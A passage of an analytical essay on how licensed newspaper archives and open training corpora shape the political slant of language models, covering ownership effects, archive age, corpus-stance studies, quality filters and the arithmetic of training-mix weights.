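*Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of a later book by Groseclose, calls citations "a highly indirect measure of bias". It suggests looking at choices that reach readers more directly, such as whether bad economic news makes the front page more often when one party holds the White House.

### Readers, sharers and annotators

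Budak, Goel and Rao measured slant more directly in *Fair and Balanced?* (2016) by having 749 online judges read and rate 10,502 political stories from 15 major American outlets, including how each story portrayed the two parties. The outlets fell in roughly the expected order but were closer together than people generally believe, differing mainly in their coverage of political scandals. They mostly showed a leaning by criticising one party more than the other, and seldom by praising the one they favoured.

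Human readers can recognise sarcasm and hostility that counting phrases would not detect. But a reader who sees one article cannot know which stories the newspaper left out, so these ratings capture the choice of topics only if researchers compare topics separately, as Budak, Goel and Rao did. Human rating is also expensive, so researchers would have to rate a sample of an archive containing several million articles.

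Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of crawler blocking used audience scores produced by Robertson and colleagues (2018). Robertson and colleagues linked half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registration records and scored each site from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). They did not look at any articles. The scores broadly agree with expert ratings and with similar data from Facebook.

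However, these scores measure a site's audience. People may share an article to mock it, and a site that publishes strongly partisan columnists from both sides could score the same as one that publishes only weather forecasts. Each score also covers a whole site, so it cannot separate a newspaper's political coverage from its recipes.

Language models learn from the text of articles, so labels on single articles are the most relevant measure of slant for training. Braghieri and colleagues (2024) collected 4,434 articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019, and human annotators judged the political leaning of each one. Many other datasets give every article the label of its outlet, so even a football report in the *Wall Street Journal* would be labelled right-wing or left-wing.

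Article labels also contain errors, particularly when software assigns them instead of people. Ceron and colleagues tested a classifier made from two language models on 2,923 of the Braghieri articles. It correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Including the articles it wrongly put in each group, it would have reported about 1.4 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the human labels. The same classifier could make a licensed archive look further to the right than it is.

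People also disagree with each other, more on some topics than others. Two annotators labelled 200 documents from a training corpus for Ceron and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### The same newspaper, left and right

In an earlier draft of their study, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) compared their phrase index with the think-tank scores for the six newspapers that both measures covered.

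| Newspaper | Think-tank score (higher is more liberal) | Position on the phrase index |
|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 85.1 | Second furthest right |
| *The New York Times* | 73.7 | Left, close to the next two papers |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 70.0 | Left |
| *The Washington Post* | 66.6 | Left |
| *USA Today* | 63.4 | Slightly left of the three above |
| *The Washington Times* | 35.4 | Furthest right |

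Both measures put *The Washington Times* furthest to the right, but they disagree about *USA Today* and place the *Journal* on opposite sides. Judged by the think tanks it cites, the *Journal* is about as liberal as the average Democrat in Congress.

Subject matter may explain part of the disagreement over the *Journal*. The Republican phrase list contains "economic growth", "natural gas", "retirement accounts" and "government spending", which a business newspaper has to print whatever its politics. The think-tank score rests on only four months of the paper in early 2002, though Groseclose and Milyo cite other evidence for their result, including a study of economic headlines that ranked the *Journal* second most liberal of ten newspapers. Editorials cannot explain the disagreement, since both measures tried to leave them out.

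Those editorials are conservative, and Groseclose and Milyo expected that including them would move the *Journal*'s score to the right. The *Journal* is an extreme case, but newspapers' news and editorials commonly differ in slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that a considerable part of the variation in news slant was unrelated to which candidates the papers endorsed. A newspaper's archive usually holds both news and opinion, so two developers with the same licence would train on text with different slants if only one of them filtered out opinion articles.

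### Readers matter more than owners, on average

AI companies sign contracts with publishing groups more often than with single newspapers, so the effect of a licensed archive depends on whether the group's titles share a slant. The archive will shift a model's politics in one direction if the owner imposes a common slant on all the titles, but the slants will partly cancel out if each title matches the politics of its own readers.

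American local newspapers mostly fit the second description. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied 429 papers with a definable local market, 346 of which shared an owner with another paper in the sample. Before any adjustment, the correlation between a paper's slant and the average slant of its owner's other papers was 0.29. But owners tend to buy papers in similar places. After they adjusted for the state and for how the local market voted, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

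The politics of potential readers accounted for 22% of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state, and the identity of the owner accounted for 4%. Political donations by newspaper companies and their executives did not predict slant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether slant and readers' politics are linked because newspapers persuade their readers. They used church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how a place votes but is unlikely to result from what its newspaper printed in 2005. The part of local politics that church attendance predicts had about the same relationship with slant as local politics overall, although the estimate is less precise. This supports the idea that newspapers adapt to their readers.

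Most of the measured variation in slant is probably noise, so the owner's 4% share of it would be nearer 10% of the real variation. The readers' share would be nearer 60%. The margin of error on the 4% runs from zero to about 13%, and the upper end would be around a third of the real variation by the same rough calculation. The data show that readers matter more than owners, but they do not rule out a moderate effect of owners.

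Gentzkow and Shapiro left *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and *The Christian Science Monitor* out of this analysis because these papers have no local market. This is a more serious gap for the question of licensing, since AI companies have paid most for national papers like these.

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) examines 39 changes of newspaper ownership and uses the slant of the buyer's other outlets as a stand-in for the slant the buyer prefers. If buyers imposed their preferences, the gap between the acquired paper and those outlets should narrow after the purchase, but it did not. Gentzkow and Shapiro had earlier studied three acquisitions and also found no clear movement.

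This proxy works only if owners want the same slant at all their papers. The test would not detect the influence of an owner who lets small papers take whatever slant suits their towns but takes a close interest in one prestigious title.

### Purchases that changed the coverage

Some owners have changed the coverage of the outlets they bought. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, studied local television stations acquired in 2017 by the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large American owner with a conservative reputation. They compared the stations' news programmes with others in the same markets, which had the same potential viewers and the same events to cover. After the purchase, the Sinclair stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. The stations also lost a small number of viewers relative to their competitors,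 which is hard to explain if Sinclair was only responding to audience demand.

Similarly, *Hosting Media Bias*, by Cagé and colleagues, found that French broadcast channels gave more speaking time to the radical right after the businessman Vincent Bolloré took control of them.

Rupert Murdoch bought *The Wall Street Journal*, whose archive is now licensed, in 2007. In *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2018) collected every front-page story and editorial over 27 months and compared the change at the *Journal* with the change at *The New York Times*. The *Journal*'s front page carried markedly more politics after the sale, while the amount of political content on its opinion pages did not change. Comparisons with *USA Today* and *The Washington Post* gave similar results. This is good evidence that an owner can change what a newspaper covers, but a paper can publish more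 political news without changing its slant.

*Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) covers many more changes of owner. It follows pairs of outlets that gained or lost a common owner and measures how their content changed relative to pairs whose ownership status stayed the same. In one set of estimates, the seven largest ownership events, each involving more than 100 pairs of outlets, had an average effect on content about five times that of the 85 smaller events. In another set, which included only three large events, the ratio was about 15 to one.

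So a typical purchase changes little, while a purchase by or from a very large group can make many outlets more or less alike. Outlets with the same owner may have similar content only because they reprint the same stories. Reprinting would still matter somewhat for a training corpus, because it gives one version of events more weight unless the developer removes the duplicates.

### How both sets of findings can be right

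The draft by Gentzkow and Shapiro contains a simple model that accommodates both. An owner cares about profit and also about the newspaper's politics, and chooses a slant that is a weighted average of what readers want and what the owner wants:

$$y^*=\frac{m}{m+\lambda}\,y_{\text{readers}}+\frac{\lambda}{m+\lambda}\,y_{\text{owner}}$$

Here *m* is the profit from each reader, and *λ* is the strength of the owner's political preference. Suppose that readers prefer a slant of 0.45 and the owner prefers 0.60. An owner for whom profit counts 19 times as much as politics will choose about 0.46, a shift that readers are unlikely to notice. If profit and politics count equally, the owner will choose about 0.53.

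Most American newspaper chains in 2005 probably behaved like the first owner. Sinclair and Bolloré seem closer to the second, and researchers studied them partly because their politics were already conspicuous. Ownership can account for a small share of the total variation in slant and still have a large effect at a particular newspaper. If ten owners like these had each moved one paper by a full standard deviation in a study of 429 newspapers, they would have added only about 2% to the total variation, which is within the 4% that Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute to ownership.

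It is uncertain how much profit an owner loses by ignoring readers' preferences. The published study estimated that moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant reduces variable profit by 18%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The earlier draft estimated a circulation loss of around 3%, which in the model means an equal percentage loss of profit, and a wealthy owner might accept a loss that small.

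Owners can also influence coverage of a few subjects without moving a broad index. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which found that newspapers covered the Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. An index built from a year's coverage of many topics, from stem cells to Social Security, would barely reflect that difference. But it might affect a language model's answers on telecommunications policy if the archive supplied much of the model's training text on the subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro also warn that their results may not hold in countries with less press freedom or more state ownership, and they mention Silvio Berlusconi's influence over the Italian media as an example.

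For licensing, knowing the particular owner is therefore more informative than any general rule about ownership. A group of local papers that follow their readers could supply a politically mixed archive under a single contract. In the 2000s, for instance, The New York Times Company owned newspapers in New York City, where 28% of voters were Republican by Gentzkow and Shapiro's measure, and in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where 67% were. A group whose owner has imposed a political line would supply a more uniform archive, even if it included many titles.

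### An archive is older than its newspaper's reputation

When people call a newspaper conservative, they usually mean the one on sale today. A licence that includes the archive also covers what earlier editors printed, sometimes for earlier owners. The archive's slant is the average over all those years, weighted by how much text each contributes:

$$S_{\text{archive}}=\sum_t w_t\,s_t$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the newspaper's slant in year *t* and *w<sub>t</sub>* is that year's share of the text.

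A hypothetical newspaper publishes the same amount every year for 30 years. Its slant is 0.45 for the first 25 years, then a new owner moves it to 0.55, where higher numbers are further right. The archive averages 0.47. If the rest of the training corpus averages 0.50, the archive is to the left of the corpus even though the newspaper's current coverage is to the right of it. Anyone who judged the licence by the newspaper's current slant would therefore predict a shift in the wrong direction.

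The same difficulty arises in practice with *The Wall Street Journal*. The think-tank score uses articles from 2002 and the phrase index uses articles from 2005, both before Murdoch bought the paper, so neither measures how its news pages have leaned since. OpenAI's announcement does not give dates for the archived articles, which may come from both before and after the sale.

A newspaper's slant can also change under the same owner. Using a preliminary version of their index, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers' slant tended to change with local voting between 2000 and 2004. They warn that this may partly reflect the papers' influence on voters. Either way, a slant score from one year is an unreliable guide to a paper's slant over the next decade.

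The differences become very large in archives that go back to the nineteenth century. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites an estimate that 95% of American daily and weekly papers claimed loyalty to a party in 1850. By 1980, only 9% of dailies identified themselves as Democratic or Republican. The archive of a newspaper now known for neutrality may therefore contain decades of open support for a party whose positions have since changed. It is unclear how much those old articles would affect a model's answers about present-day policy, since few of them concern rent caps or childcare in anything like their modern form.

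A measure of an archive's slant must also work for every year the archive covers. "Embryonic stem" was one of the partisan phrases in Congress in 2005, but it would be useless for articles from 1985, and "death tax" will not distinguish newspapers by slant in a year when nobody is arguing about inheritance. Researchers would have to draw up a new list for each period, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for 2000 and 2004. Scores based on Twitter sharing cannot cover the years before Twitter existed. Researchers could avoid both problems by labeling individual articles, sampled separately from each year and from the news and opinion pages, but annotators would still have to decide whether to judge a 1995 article by the politics of 1995 or by today's.

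The slant of the training text also depends on how heavily the developer weights each part of the archive, so even a perfect measurement of the archive would not determine it. In the imaginary newspaper above, showing the model the last five years seven times and everything else once would raise the average slant of the training text from 0.47 to 0.51. This would move the text from the left of the surrounding corpus to the right of it without adding or removing any articles.

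## What training corpora contain, and whether models match them

Judging how far a licensed archive differs politically from the rest of a training corpus requires knowing the slant of both. Commercial developers keep their corpora secret, but a few research groups publish theirs. Three studies have measured the political slant of these open corpora and compared it with models' answers. They report that the two match. This match is weaker evidence about any one publisher than it looks, mainly because the corpora are so similar.

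### Mostly neutral, and more left than right

The most detailed of the three is by Ceron and colleagues. Its first version covered the training data of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Later revisions added Olmo 3's data and two older corpora, RefinedWeb (used to train the Falcon models) and the Pile (used to train the Pythia models).

Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus takes up 22.4 terabytes, far too much to label, so the researchers drew a random sample. Their program kept the first *N* documents it read, then let each later document, number *i*, replace a randomly chosen one of those kept with probability *N*/*i*. This gave every document the same chance of selection. Excluding code and non-English text, they sampled 299,915 documents from Dolma, the pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from Dolmino, the mid-training mix.

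Language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral, using a prompt that directed them to its vocabulary, policy positions, emphasis and omissions. The prompt's examples of partisan vocabulary include "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left, a pair that also causes problems in phrase counts of newspapers. The models could therefore be slightly more likely to label a dry article about inheritance as left.

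In Dolma, 4.2% of the documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. Nearly everything else had little to do with politics. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents from six datasets by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming exercises and arithmetic problems. A group about government and elections held 658 documents, so "neutral" also covers some even-handed political reporting. Much of a licensed archive would probably be classed as neutral too, since human annotators gave that label to 60% of the American news articles in the validation set (2,659 of 4,434).

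Among documents that took a side, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. In the revised study, the pretraining corpora had 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the two post-training datasets had 6.28 and 4.46. The original figures for Olmo 2 were higher, at about 2.8 for Dolma, 3.1 for Dolmino, and 11.8 and 6.3 for the post-training data. Both the data and the labelling models changed between the two versions, so it's hard to say which lowered the ratios.

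Labelling error is a bigger concern than sampling error, which is tiny with this many documents. On the validation articles, the classifier's labels gave a ratio of 1.4, while the human labels gave 1.8. If the classifier erred in the same proportion on the pretraining corpora, the true ratios would be around 2.1 to 3.3.

That correction probably doesn't carry over to web pages. On their own, the classifier's two models wrongly assigned a political lean to 9% and 10% of the neutral news articles. If they did so as often on web pages, these errors alone would exceed Dolma's entire partisan share of under 6%. Web pages must therefore be easier to label neutral than news articles, and the error rate on them is unknown. It seems safe to conclude that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, but whether the ratio is nearer two or three is much less certain.

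The ratios also count documents, while a model learns from tokens. A long magazine essay and a short blog post each count once.

The high ratios after pretraining should also be read with caution. Post-training data contain far less political text, and only 242 of the 193,447 documents from Olmo 2's example answers leaned right. Several of the most common topics in the partisan part of Olmo 3's example answers have keywords such as "stereotypes", "respect" and "harmful". Some of this "left-leaning" text probably consists of polite refusals to write something offensive rather than arguments for policies such as higher taxes.

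### Newspapers on the left, blogs on the right

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents came from different kinds of website. In the first version of the study, Ceron and colleagues examined the 25 most frequent sources on each side. In Dolma, highly ranked news outlets among these sources supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, the news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 7% and 21%. The largest sources overall were the blogging platforms BlogSpot and WordPress.

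If commercial corpora resemble these, another establishment newspaper with a mild left lean would add more of a kind of text they already contain in quantity. A professionally edited conservative newspaper would be more unusual, especially in a mid-training mix like Dolmino. Its archive would differ from the rest of the text in both its politics and the kind of writing that expresses them.

The revised study also counted documents from specific news outlets. It classed an outlet as left-leaning if annotators had labelled more of its articles left than right, ignoring neutral ones, and as right-leaning otherwise. This gave 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues then matched the web addresses of sampled documents to these 94 outlets and kept only the documents that their classifier had labelled left or right. They divided the resulting counts by all the documents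 sampled from each dataset, including neutral ones, rather than by the number of news articles or political documents, so the percentages should be expected to be small.

The estimate they call "classifier-free" still depends on a classifier, which chose the documents to count. The list of 94 outlets is also skewed to the left. A corpus with the same number of partisan documents from each outlet would contain 3.7 from the left for every one from the right.

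An earlier version of the study corrected for this by giving more weight to each document from the rarer, right-leaning outlets. After weighting, left-leaning outlets accounted for 59.3% of the documents from left- and right-leaning outlets in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65.3% in Dolmino. The news in these corpora therefore leans left by more than the list of outlets alone would produce.

Whether that counts as an imbalance depends on the standard of comparison. The 94 outlets are the most visited in the United States, and about three quarters of them fall on the left by this measure. A corpus that matched American online news would therefore lean left, while one with equal amounts from each side would over-represent the right. For licensing, what matters is the mixture the developer actually used, regardless of which standard is fairer.

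### Eight issues and one pattern

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues had a language model decide whether each partisan document supported or opposed eight broad policies. With *S* supporting and *O* opposing documents, a corpus's stance on a policy is

$$S_{\text{pol}}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1, if every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1. The table applies this formula to their published counts for the Olmo 2 data and the two older corpora. The last column covers the preference judgements used in post-training.

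| Policy | Dolma | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
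| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.78 |

The models' stances, measured with the European voting-advice statements, are similar to those in the training datasets. The correlation between the two averaged 0.88 across pairs of models and datasets.

The correlation of 0.88 is high, but it comes from only eight data points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.98 by the usual approximation.

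A model can also reach a correlation of 0.88 just by landing on the same side of each issue as the corpus. If a model scored exactly +1 on the four policies that Dolma's documents favour and −1 on the four they oppose, its stances would correlate with Dolma's at 0.93 and with the Pile's at 0.90. Those sides are the familiar centre-left ones, so anything else that moved a model towards a conventional centre-left package, such as the developer's instructions to the people who rate its answers, would produce a similar correlation.

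The average correlation is also fairly insensitive to classification errors. In an earlier version of the study, which used an older classifier, the pretraining documents on balance opposed an open foreign policy, while in the current counts they favour it. The average correlation rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, although the set of models also changed.

Foreign policy is hard to compare because the questionnaire statements on it are mostly about the European Union, while the documents are about subjects such as the Middle East, Guantánamo and American trade. A match there would not mean that the model had learned an opinion about the European Union from the documents.

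The larger difficulty is visible in the table. Every column has the same signs, and the pretraining columns are close to copies of one another. Ceron and colleagues report that the four pretraining corpora in their revised study correlate at 0.96 on average, with the lowest pair at 0.93 and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with corpus *A*, which trained it, and *A* correlates at 0.96 with corpus *B*, which the model never saw. The arithmetic of correlations then confines the model's match with *B* to the range

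$$r_{MB}=r_{MA}\,r_{AB}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

or 0.71 to 0.98. A model that has never seen a word of *B* cannot help matching it well, and may match it better than the corpus it learned from.

The match therefore cannot show which corpus shifted a model's political dispositions, and a single publisher's archive is far smaller than a corpus. The eight correlations would look about the same whether *The Wall Street Journal* had supplied 1% of Dolma or none of it.

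RefinedWeb and the Pile each differed significantly from both of Olmo 3's corpora in how strongly their documents took sides on economic policy and on foreign policy. A researcher would need differences like these to trace a model's position to one corpus, because they predict different answers from models trained on different text. Comparing the corpora on eight broad issues yields too few such differences to do this.

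The teams that built these corpora used different filters and made different choices about books, forums and scientific papers, but the political profile hardly changed. The corpora are not independent samples, since much of their text comes from the same public web. Still, if such different curation strategies leave the profile nearly intact, one licensed newspaper mixed into pretraining at its natural weight is unlikely to shift it.

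### Abortion, taxes and the Supreme Court

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines C4, a corpus of filtered web pages that Google made from Common Crawl and used for its T5 and PaLM models. The study covers 15 sensitive topics and uses a language model to label documents while playing several personas. Using several personas is meant to reduce the effect of any one persona's politics, though the same model plays all of them.

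They also used equivalence tests. When an ordinary significance test finds no lean, the topic may be balanced, or there may be too few documents to detect a lean. An equivalence test checks whether any lean is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, so it can support the claim that a topic is balanced.

You et al. found strong progressive leanings in C4 on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but relative balance on economic topics. The economic finding appears to conflict with Ceron et al.'s counts from Dolma, where 2,134 documents opposed liberal economic policy and 681 supported it. However, the two studies measured different things, and Ceron et al. counted only documents already labelled partisan, which would make any lean look stronger. Economic writing can be balanced overall even if the partisan documents within it mostly take one side.

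The disagreement matters because business newspapers are prominent in the licensing deals. A pro-market archive would tilt web text to the right if that text is balanced on economics, but would partly offset an existing lean if the text is three to one against free markets. The archive would push the model to the right in both cases, but the two studies imply different conclusions about where the model would end up.

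*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used much more specific questions, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects from lethal injection to religious gatherings during the pandemic. A survey had already asked Americans whether they agreed with each ruling. Eight models answered each question 30 times, in six wordings. Xu and colleagues also searched five training corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5.

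Two versions of the original OLMo model, which was trained on Dolma, correlated with that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, correlations this strong are very unlikely to be due to chance. The models mostly did not match the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the differences between their correlations were statistically significant, which the comparison on eight issues did not do. They used the Williams test, which accounts for the two correlations involving the same model and overlapping opinions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the open corpus nearest to its own training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The difference was not significant, so these results don't show whether the model resembles its corpus or simply resembles Democrats.

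The same test would be nearly useless on eight issues and two corpora that correlate at 0.96. If a model correlated at 0.88 with its own corpus, its correlation with the other would have to be about 0.76 or lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

Even with 32 cases, every model except T0 and BLOOMZ correlated significantly with the web corpora Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whichever of them it had trained on, so the match was not specific to a model's own training data. GPT-4o matched all three corpora better than it matched any human group, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. BLOOMZ, which is multilingual, did not correlate significantly with any corpus tested against it, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its views come from text in other languages.

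The general agreement could also arise because one of the eight language models under study rated the documents. If it sometimes rated a document by how well the court's ruling fit its own leanings, those leanings would affect the corpus scores, which would then match any model with similar leanings. Its ratings agreed with a human annotator's at 0.68, compared with 0.76 between two humans on a smaller sample, so most of the signal is probably real, but the rater's leanings may have affected some of the scores.

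A few of the scores look strange. Documents about whether investigators could obtain Donald Trump's financial records averaged only about 1.5 out of 5 for support of the court's decision in each of two cases. About 85% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans agreed with those decisions, so a left-leaning corpus should score high. Perhaps the ratings reflected the wording of the question, or the tone of stories full of lawyers' objections, rather than the writers' sympathies.

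Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the OLMo models and their post-training data. This is weak evidence that the data had no effect, because one post-training dataset contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

On the narrower questions, Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR closely resembled one another, while C4 and the Pile were somewhat less similar to them. On the eight broad issues, the Pile had looked almost the same as the other corpora. Narrower questions seem to reveal differences between corpora that broad ones do not, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect a smaller source.

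### How much weight news already gets

Developers usually use an automatic quality filter to decide how much of the news they collect to use in training. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter is a simple statistical classifier that learns which words and short phrases distinguish books, Wikipedia and a corpus called OpenWebText from random web pages, then scores new pages by how closely they resemble the chosen sources.

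OpenWebText is an open replica of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2. It consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least three others had voted up. News dominates it. The BBC and *The Guardian* each supplied 1.5% of the documents, *The Washington Post* 1.2%, *The New York Times* and Reuters 1.1% each, and the *Daily Mail* 0.77%. The most popular 1% of websites supplied 75% of the total. Reddit's users were younger and more liberal than the public (43% called themselves liberal in 2016 and 19% conservative), and they did not know that their votes were selecting training data for a language model.

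A filter trained on such text gives higher scores to pages that resemble it. Gururangan and colleagues' filter scored articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers lower than professional news. Among school opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Articles from schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but so did those from urban, wealthy and well-educated places, which often lean Democratic.

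The filter's scores did not differ detectably between about 9,900 articles from outlets with high factual ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The filter gives high scores to text in newspaper style, including fabricated stories. A licensed archive would therefore score well, but so would much of the partisan press, which would cost the developer nothing.

Publishers have done their own counts of how much of their content is in training data, and they have an interest in finding a lot. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,200 news organisations, published *How the pervasive copying of expressive works* (2023), co-written by lawyers, to argue that training on its members' articles infringes copyright. It reports that curated training datasets give publishers' content between 5 and almost 100 times as much weight as Common Crawl does.

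Executives at Ziff Davis, a digital publisher that belongs to the Alliance, reached a similar result the following year. Fifteen large publishers supplied nearly 10% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, according to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024), which notes that Ziff Davis had not yet struck a big licensing deal of its own. Digital Content Next, another trade body for publishers, reports the study's finding that content from the large media companies made up 0.44% of Common Crawl and 12.04% of OpenWebText2, a later corpus of the same type as OpenWebText, or 27 times the share. The executives wrote that AI companies had "quantifiably prioritized" this content, as quoted in MediaPost's *Take The Best, Leave The Rest*.

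The counts are plausible. In the academic figures for OpenWebText, the nine largest news sites together supply about 10% of the documents, though the two lists of outlets may differ. The interpretation is more doubtful. OpenWebText contains the links that Reddit users liked, so the developers chose a method that favours news but did not select individual publishers. OpenWebText is also small and old. The BBC's 1.5% amounted to 116,000 documents, which at 800 tokens each would make up about 0.0006% of a modern corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

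Newer filters don't seem to give the press anything like 12%. The crawler-blocking study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated highly factual supplied less than 0.5% of the tokens in FineWeb, close to the publishers' own figure for unfiltered Common Crawl. That share may shrink as publishers withdraw. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 had opted out of Common Crawl by April 2026, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*. The heavy weighting of news in the publishers' studies therefore describes how OpenAI built models around 2019 and 2020 better than it describes a corpus in 2026. A developer that wants that weighting now has to apply it deliberately.

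### One newspaper among trillions of tokens

A worked example shows how much depends on that decision. Assume that a newspaper publishes 200 articles a day, each 600 words long, every day for 30 years, and that a token is three quarters of a word. The archive then holds

$$\frac{200\times600\times365\times30}{0.75}\approx1.75\text{ billion tokens}$$

This is a generous estimate for one title. It uses 800 tokens per article, while the cleaned Bonnier archive, which covers a whole Swedish publishing group, averages about 580.

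Assume further that none of the archive was in the corpus before, and that it replaces other text, so the totals stay the same. In a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the newspaper would make up 0.012%. In a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, it would make up 1.75%, or 150 times as much. For an archive of *A* tokens that the developer shows *k* times in a stage of *T* tokens, the share is

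$$w=\frac{kA}{T}$$

so repeating the archive seven times, as Olmo 3's developers did with their best web pages, multiplies either share by seven.

These are shares of everything, including the Python exercises. On a political question, the more relevant share is of the text that takes a side on it, and a newspaper has much more of that than the average web page. Suppose that 5% of the newspaper's articles take a side on free-market economic policy and 1% of other documents do. (In the Dolma sample the figure was a little under 1%.) If documents are of equal length, the newspaper's share of the side-taking text is

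$$q=\frac{5w}{5w+(1-w)}$$

In this example, the other documents have an average stance of −0.5 on this policy, close to Dolma's, and the newspaper has a stance of +0.5. The newspaper's figures are invented, but they describe a fairly committed pro-market paper.

| Where the archive goes | Share of all tokens | Share of side-taking text | Average stance of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
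| Pretraining, once | 0.012% | 0.06% | −0.50 |
| Pretraining, seven times | 0.08% | 0.4% | −0.50 |
| Mid-training, once | 1.75% | 8% | −0.42 |
| Mid-training, seven times | 12.3% | 41% | −0.09 |

The newspaper makes almost no difference to the pretraining text, even when repeated seven times. In mid-training, a single pass makes a noticeable difference to the text, and seven passes almost cancel its original lean. Seven passes would be extreme, since one newspaper would take up an eighth of a stage that also has to teach mathematics and programming. Two or three passes are more plausible.

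Licensing from a larger publisher can increase news text's share of the training mix as much as repeating a smaller archive does. Ten newspapers of this size under one contract would make up 17.5% of the mid-training mix in a single pass, though their stances would reinforce each other only if they shared a slant.

The licence would usually shift the text less if crawlers had already collected part of the archive, or if the newspaper had changed its position during those 30 years.

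The last column gives the average stance of the text in one training stage. Neither it nor the other figures predict the model's stance, because a model that reaches mid-training has already learned from trillions of other tokens. A single pass over the archive during mid-training is again about 0.012% of the training text from both stages combined. Whether it is more accurate to measure the archive against mid-training alone or against both stages depends on how much more the later text influences the model. Corpus counts cannot determine this, so it requires experiments that change the text and then measure the model.

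There is some direct evidence that an outlet's frequency in training data is a poor guide to its influence, at least on which news sources models favour, a related kind of preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* ranked news outlets by how strongly models favoured stories carrying their names. It then counted the documents in several open corpora that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The two rankings did not agree, as they should have if models absorbed reputations in proportion to how often they came up. The counts are approximate because the models' real training data were not public. Still, an outlet's frequency did not predict how models treated its own name, and its effect on their views about taxes is probably harder to predict.

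## Experiments that train models on partisan news

Researchers can measure how far slanted text shifts a model by comparing the model's answers before and after training on it. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with partisan news in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, and several later teams borrowed their method. The models generally shifted in the expected direction, mostly by small amounts. Later experiments produced much larger shifts with far less text, but they mostly used ready-made answers to political questions instead of articles.

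### Six partisan corpora

Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by training them further on chosen text with each model's original prediction task. They made six versions of each model. Three were trained on news, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, as rated by the media-ratings website AllSides. The other three were trained on Reddit posts, one each for left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. The researchers filtered out hateful text because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

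The six corpora were similar in size. Judging by the number and average length of the posts, the Reddit corpora each held between 33 and 47 million tokens, less than 1% of the cleaned Bonnier archive.

The researchers scored the models with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." It produces an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words and cannot write a reply, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 generated a short reply, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

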